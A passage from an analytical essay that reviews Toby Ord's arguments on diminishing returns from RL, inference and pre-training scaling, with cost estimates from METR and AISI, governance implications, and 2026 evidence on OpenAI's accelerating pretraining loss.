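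A LessWrong commenter noticed that the information argument doesn't explain a shallow slope. If RL always provided 10,000 times less information than pre-training, its curve on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis would shift to the right but stay equally steep. Ord accepted this and suggested that growing chains of thought might account for the shallow slope. During DeepSeek-R1's training, chains grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. The commenter thought the effect was real but smaller than Ord estimated, with R between T^1.5 and T² instead of T³.

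Because these relationships are exponents, small disagreements about them greatly change the compute estimates. The commenter estimates that matching a GPT generation takes 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute. If a better algorithm doubled the slope of RL and the rest of Ord's conversion stayed the same, the increase needed would also be 1,000 times. These figures weaken his claim that RL can't deliver even one more such step. His claim that cheap RL is ending holds up better, since even a thousandfold increase from Grok 4's position would multiply the training bill by about 500.

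The conversion also assumes that both kinds of compute can reach the same score. Another LessWrong commenter argued that the point of RL is to raise the level at which extra inference stops helping, and asked whether Grok 4's purely pre-trained version could match the finished model if it ran 100 times as long. Ord answered that RL matters mainly because it makes more inference useful. His answer is compatible with the objection, and it means there is no exchange rate between the two kinds of compute for tasks a model can't do however long it runs.

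A different worry is that RL works mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord suspects that companies now improve the skills they choose to train, with less benefit for other skills, so benchmark scores have become a poorer guide to untested abilities.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI agent completes 50% of the time. Agents' time horizons have grown exponentially for years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord asks how much of this growth comes from spending more on each task. He defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need.

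METR published a chart of time horizon against cost for several models, and Ord took two points from each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. The "saturation point" is where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a cut-off he admits is somewhat arbitrary. At their sweet spots, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more at their saturation points, where Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, GPT-5 reached $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 on tasks of an hour and a half.

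Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls the correlation "weak, but clear" and the evidence moderate. He had few models, calculated no trend line and did not plot cost against release date. Some curves jump at the end because certain models give their answers only at the last moment. METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates, which Ord suspects were several times too high. Epoch AI adds that every model in the comparison was at the frontier when it came out, so the chart can't show how quickly an older capability gets cheaper.

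The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured the effect of token budgets more directly. Its *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports tests on cybersecurity tasks using a stricter horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million per task lengthened the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14.

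Using 20 times as many tokens made the horizon seven times as long, so each human hour of work took nearly three times as many tokens. That fits Ord's account of costs rising near a model's limit. The result is also far from saturation by his definition, since a 10% increase in tokens lengthened the horizon by about 6%.

The dollar figures are less alarming than Ord's. In an earlier study, AISI put the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10 and the maximum below $60. Prices and models differ between the two studies, but even $60 for a task that takes a human 14 hours is only about $4 per hour of human work.

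AISI also found that newer models gain more from additional compute than older ones. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Part of recent progress therefore appears only when users spend more, as Ord argued. But he also said in January 2025 that a steeper response to compute would count as substantial progress.

It is less clear whether longer tasks inherently cost more per hour of human work. AISI looked at the cheapest successful run for each task and found that tokens rise with human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. On that fit, tokens per human hour stay level or fall as tasks get longer. But AISI's own illustration, in which a minute's work takes thousands of tokens, an hour's takes millions and a week's takes billions, suggests a much steeper rise.

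Ord later asked whether ten times the tokens helps an AI as much as ten times the time helps a person. He guesses that returns worsen somewhat once a chain of thought outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, and the model has to work from compressed summaries of its earlier thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol's window holds a million tokens. AISI still saw new successes above 10 million tokens, especially where agents could check their work by running code. On a healthcare benchmark, where feedback was weak, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

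### Consequences for governance

Ord set out the policy implications in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025. They depend on whether companies use the extra inference mainly to serve customers or in their own training programmes.

Some rules apply to a model only when its training compute exceeds a set threshold. Ord argued that rapid growth in inference compute at deployment would stop this approach from working, because training compute would no longer indicate what a system can do. By his conversion, a developer who stayed at a tenth of the threshold could make up the difference with about 32 times the inference compute.

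*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a similar rate of about 25 but concludes that training compute thresholds still partly work. Extra tokens eventually stop helping, and models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget. Larger models also gain more per token on long, difficult tasks. A threshold therefore still identifies the systems with the highest potential, though it misses some that can match them on easier work.

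Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would matter less in Ord's scenario. The theft of a closed model's weights would also matter less, because whoever held the weights would still need a great deal of compute to get the best results. The first human-level systems would have less impact if running them cost more than hiring people. Developers would have less need for data centres that draw a lot of power, since separate queries don't have to run in one place.

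Access would become more unequal. Until a capability got cheaper, only organisations that could pay hundreds of times the consumer price per query could use it. At the rate of cost decline that Epoch AI reports, other users would get each capability a few years later, but the richest users would always have the newest ones.

In October 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Ord had written in February that inference at deployment would "lower" the importance of open-weight models, but in this version he changed the wording to "somewhat lower". The milder wording fits the evidence on costs, because many more people may be able to afford to use weights in two or three years that only a large company can afford to use today.

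Using inference during training has different consequences for companies and regulators than using it at deployment. A company could use very long reasoning to produce better answers than its model normally gives, train the model to give them quickly, and repeat the process with the improved model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. Ord said its effects could range from a revival of pre-training to a form of recursive self-improvement. The company would pay for the long reasoning once and could spread the cost over all its users, as it does with other training. A regulatory threshold that counted only the final training run would miss the compute used to produce its data.

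## Whether progress depends on ever-larger spending

### The economic case for scaling

A company can sensibly keep buying compute even when each improvement costs many times more than the last. The essay Forethought released gives several reasons why AI companies did so.

Sutskever and Amodei saw room to spend more on compute, but that room is finite. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Ord reports, a thousandfold increase takes only five years.

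The prize also looked large enough to justify the cost. Ord mentions replacing much of human labour and making scientific advances that would take people alone centuries. A company with that goal doesn't need good returns at every step, as long as it reaches it before its money runs out.

Revenue might also grow faster than the technical metrics as compute increases. Suppose revenue grows as C^p, where C is compute. Doubling compute more than doubles revenue if p is above 1, but if p is below 1, each extra unit of compute brings in less revenue than the one before. In January 2025, Ord thought it entirely possible that p is above 1.

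The last reason is self-improvement, which Ord compares to an escalator. Scaling gets the companies to the bottom of it, and AI systems that do AI research then carry progress up some number of floors before the process stops. Of the reasons, only this one would make later progress less dependent on spending.

### OpenAI's matching curves

There is little public evidence about p. In February 2026, Ben West commented in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on two OpenAI charts in which compute and revenue both tripled each year. OpenAI described a cycle in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and revenue pays for more compute. West took the argument to be that value rises exponentially along with costs. He thought it too simple to object that a task twice as long is worth only twice as much, because people are paid by the hour, and so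 can't justify more than twice the compute.

Ord believed the figures but doubted that compute drove revenue. If it did, the charts would imply that p was almost exactly 1 and stayed there while the industry moved from pre-training to RL and inference. Ord could imagine such a neat exponent in physics, but not in a relationship that depends on competition, the supply of new customers and the changing mix of costs. He thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford, or that OpenAI sets prices to make revenue keep up with investment. He didn't believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

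Under the 2020 scaling law, tripling compute lowers the loss by about 5%. If better prediction were the only link between compute and revenue, OpenAI's account would require every 5% cut in loss to triple revenue. That could happen if small gains in quality turn an unreliable tool into a usable one. But Ord's explanation also fits compute and revenue rising together, so a better test would be a year in which they grew at very different rates.

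Reverse causation would mean that the companies couldn't raise revenue in proportion just by buying more compute. They could still keep buying it for as long as revenue grew, whatever the reason.

### Whether better methods lower only the constant

Ord used Epoch AI's estimates that each year training compute grew fourfold and algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together these multiply "effective compute" by 12 a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 44% of the growth, which Ord rounds to 40%.

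Ord doesn't think gains from better algorithms overcome scaling's diminishing returns. If the compute required is k × a^20, where a is accuracy, a year of algorithmic progress divides k by three but doesn't change the exponent. He notes that computer scientists aren't impressed when someone keeps lowering the constant in front of an exponential.

But algorithmic progress that cuts the constant threefold every year makes a large difference. The fits discussed earlier imply that halving the reducible loss takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, that takes a little under two years. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, it would take about four years, so progress would continue at a bit less than half the speed.

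The exponent can change too, as the Chinchilla study shows. The 2020 advice was to put most additional compute into larger models, while the 2022 advice was to split it evenly between parameters and data. Suppose two developers start with a model like Chinchilla and each follow one of these rules. By the published Chinchilla formula, after a hundredfold increase in compute, the developer using the 2020 rule needs about 2.6 times as much compute as the other to reach the same loss. After a 10,000-fold increase, the factor is about 14. The gap grows because the 2020 rule adds data too slowly, so the reducible loss eventually falls with an exponent less than half the achievable one.

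Developers could make this correction only once, and the exponent is still small after it. Ord's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it may describe most yearly improvements. Liu and Gore's theory supports his claim for pre-training, because in it ordinary improvements change only the coefficients. The RL algorithm that Epoch AI cited is evidence against his claim for later training, because its slope is more than twice that of an older algorithm.

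Some algorithmic progress may also depend on more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the possibility that many new algorithms emerge only at new scales. If so, freezing compute would also slow the discovery of better methods, and progress would fall below the threefold rate in the example above. This would weaken Ord's claim about the constant but strengthen his claim that progress has relied on spending.

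### Cheaper results and a more expensive frontier

The cost of new AI achievements can keep rising even as old ones become cheaper to repeat. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given result falls five- to tenfold a year, but Ord is concerned with the cost of achieving a new result.

Both trends follow from Ord's figures. After three years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, a developer can match an old model with 1/27 of the compute. Over the same three years, fourfold annual growth in training compute makes the newest training run 64 times as large as the old one. The same can happen with inference. If last year's best answer cost $100 and now costs $10, a company can offer a better answer that takes 30 times as much compute as the $10 one and costs $300.

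Falling prices therefore reveal little about whether the next capability will arrive without a bigger budget.

### What Ord forecast in February 2026

In an exchange with Tremlett and forum readers, Ord predicted that the "tail-wind" from compute scaling would roughly halve. He expected scaling to still matter, but no longer to be the main factor in which company leads or how fast the field moves.

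West asked whether the push would halve again with each generation. Ord answered that he wasn't assuming a constant factor, because pre-training, RL and inference each have their own dynamics and someone might find a new way to use compute. As a rough illustration, suppose compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year while algorithmic progress stayed at threefold. Effective compute would then grow sixfold a year instead of twelvefold, which is about 28% slower on a logarithmic scale.

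Ord expected only "a bit of slowdown" in 2026. RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and he saw room for another tenfold after that. New data centres were also coming online, and time horizons might keep rising because METR's measure doesn't penalise higher inference costs. He expected appreciable slowing in 2027 and later.

Ord was neutral on whether the scaling laws would hold. The laws can remain accurate even if companies run short of money or high-quality text. He also allowed that new kinds of compute scaling might keep arriving, so that long-run progress would be a stack of S-curves, each rising quickly and then levelling off.

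The forecast relied partly on the premise that the scaling up of pre-training compute had "stalled", as Ord wrote in October 2025. That describes OpenAI better than its rivals. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so its gains over those 18 months came from post-training and RL. Meanwhile Anthropic, xAI and especially Google improved their models significantly by scaling up pre-training. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune in December that Google's progress had surprised people who thought pre-training was largely exhausted.

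Ord thought the rising costs of RL and inference would push companies back to pre-training to some extent, and that they would try to "eke" out what gains they could.

### The acceleration in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, the versions after pre-training, on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

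Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on the fitting method, but every version shows a large acceleration.

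That is a much stronger revival than "eke" suggests. Pachocki, who published the data, also disagrees with Ord about 2027. He thinks a similar avalanche of advances in pre-training could come as soon as that year.

The acceleration could still be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord suspects the shape of the graph comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data.

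Mowshowitz also raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published losses correct for this. If a new tokenizer packs the same text into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model will have a loss per token about 5% higher. The reported change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o was under 1%, so an uncorrected switch could make progress before 2026 look smaller than it was. The GPT-4o switch wouldn't explain the steep fall in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

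The data also cover only code. A developer can lower this loss by training on more code without improving the model equally at everything else.

### Why capability measures did not jump

METR found no matching break in either of two indexes that combine many test results, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and its own METR Capability Index. One might expect abilities to jump too if the base models improved so suddenly.

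The loss and the indexes had already come apart in the other direction. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155 in December, a period in which OpenAI's base-model loss hardly moved. Kaplan used a similar comparison when he published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his figures, which use Anthropic's version of the index:

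| Model | Loss on OpenAI's data | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. So RL can raise measured capability a lot even when the loss barely changes.

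Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation for the missing jump that METR researchers suggested on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens, and the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so the indexes reflect both kinds of progress. If gains from longer reasoning slowed just as the base models improved, the indexes could keep rising smoothly. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that received less review than its full reports.

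Smooth overall progress from changing sources would fit Ord's picture of stacked S-curves. It would also be evidence, at least for 2026, against his expectation that the stacked curves would soon contribute less.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different data, so only the slopes are comparable. Kaplan cautions that developers can shift the numbers by changing the training setup or the format of the test, and that a limit based on loss would push them towards RL, which might be more dangerous.

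### More compute or better methods

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, because without it nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

Rough calculations don't settle the question. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take about 30 times the compute if the 2020 exponent applied to this data, which it may not. OpenAI might have had that much available. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used the spare compute that had built up. At fourfold growth a year, compute takes about two and a half years to increase 30 times.

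GPT-4.5, however, is evidence that progress doesn't depend on spending alone. Ord put its pre-training compute at about ten times that of the models OpenAI was then using, and its loss was only about 3% below GPT-4o's. If each further tenfold increase had lowered loss by another 3%, reaching a loss of 0.76 would have taken around 30,000 times GPT-4.5's compute, which no company had. Either OpenAI found much better methods or data, or it used GPT-4.5's compute unusually inefficiently, and methods play a large role in both explanations.

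Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). He said these included models that had advanced the frontier.

That ceiling is only five times Ord's figure for GPT-4, released in 2023. At the fourfold annual growth in Ord's essay, training runs would have become 64 times larger than GPT-4's in three years, reaching about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. So frontier progress at Anthropic did not require individual runs to grow that fast. But the ceiling covers only single training runs, and a company also needs compute for experiments and serving users. Total spending could still have risen very quickly while the final runs stayed fairly small.

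### Capabilities in late 2026

METR's time horizons show no slowdown in 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

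This result is compatible with what Ord said in February, since he expected little slowing in 2026 and had warned that greater spending on inference might raise horizons. It does not test his claim about 2027.

Epoch AI found some support for Ord's suspicion that benchmarks have become a poorer guide to untested abilities. Three of its four measures of capability accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, but the fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2, did not. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

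The evidence for AI self-improvement is stronger now than when Ord wrote the essay. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Davidson infers from its report that AI labour had already made progress about twice as fast without running into a shortage of compute, though he thinks a shortage could appear later. If AI research labour can keep replacing additional compute, progress will depend less on ever-larger training budgets.

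A less dramatic explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that it may have got its boost from large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that its author still adds to, that OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in slope in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If this explanation is right, the gain belongs to a single S-curve and should eventually fade, as Ord expects. Most of the evidence that might decide between the two explanations is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.
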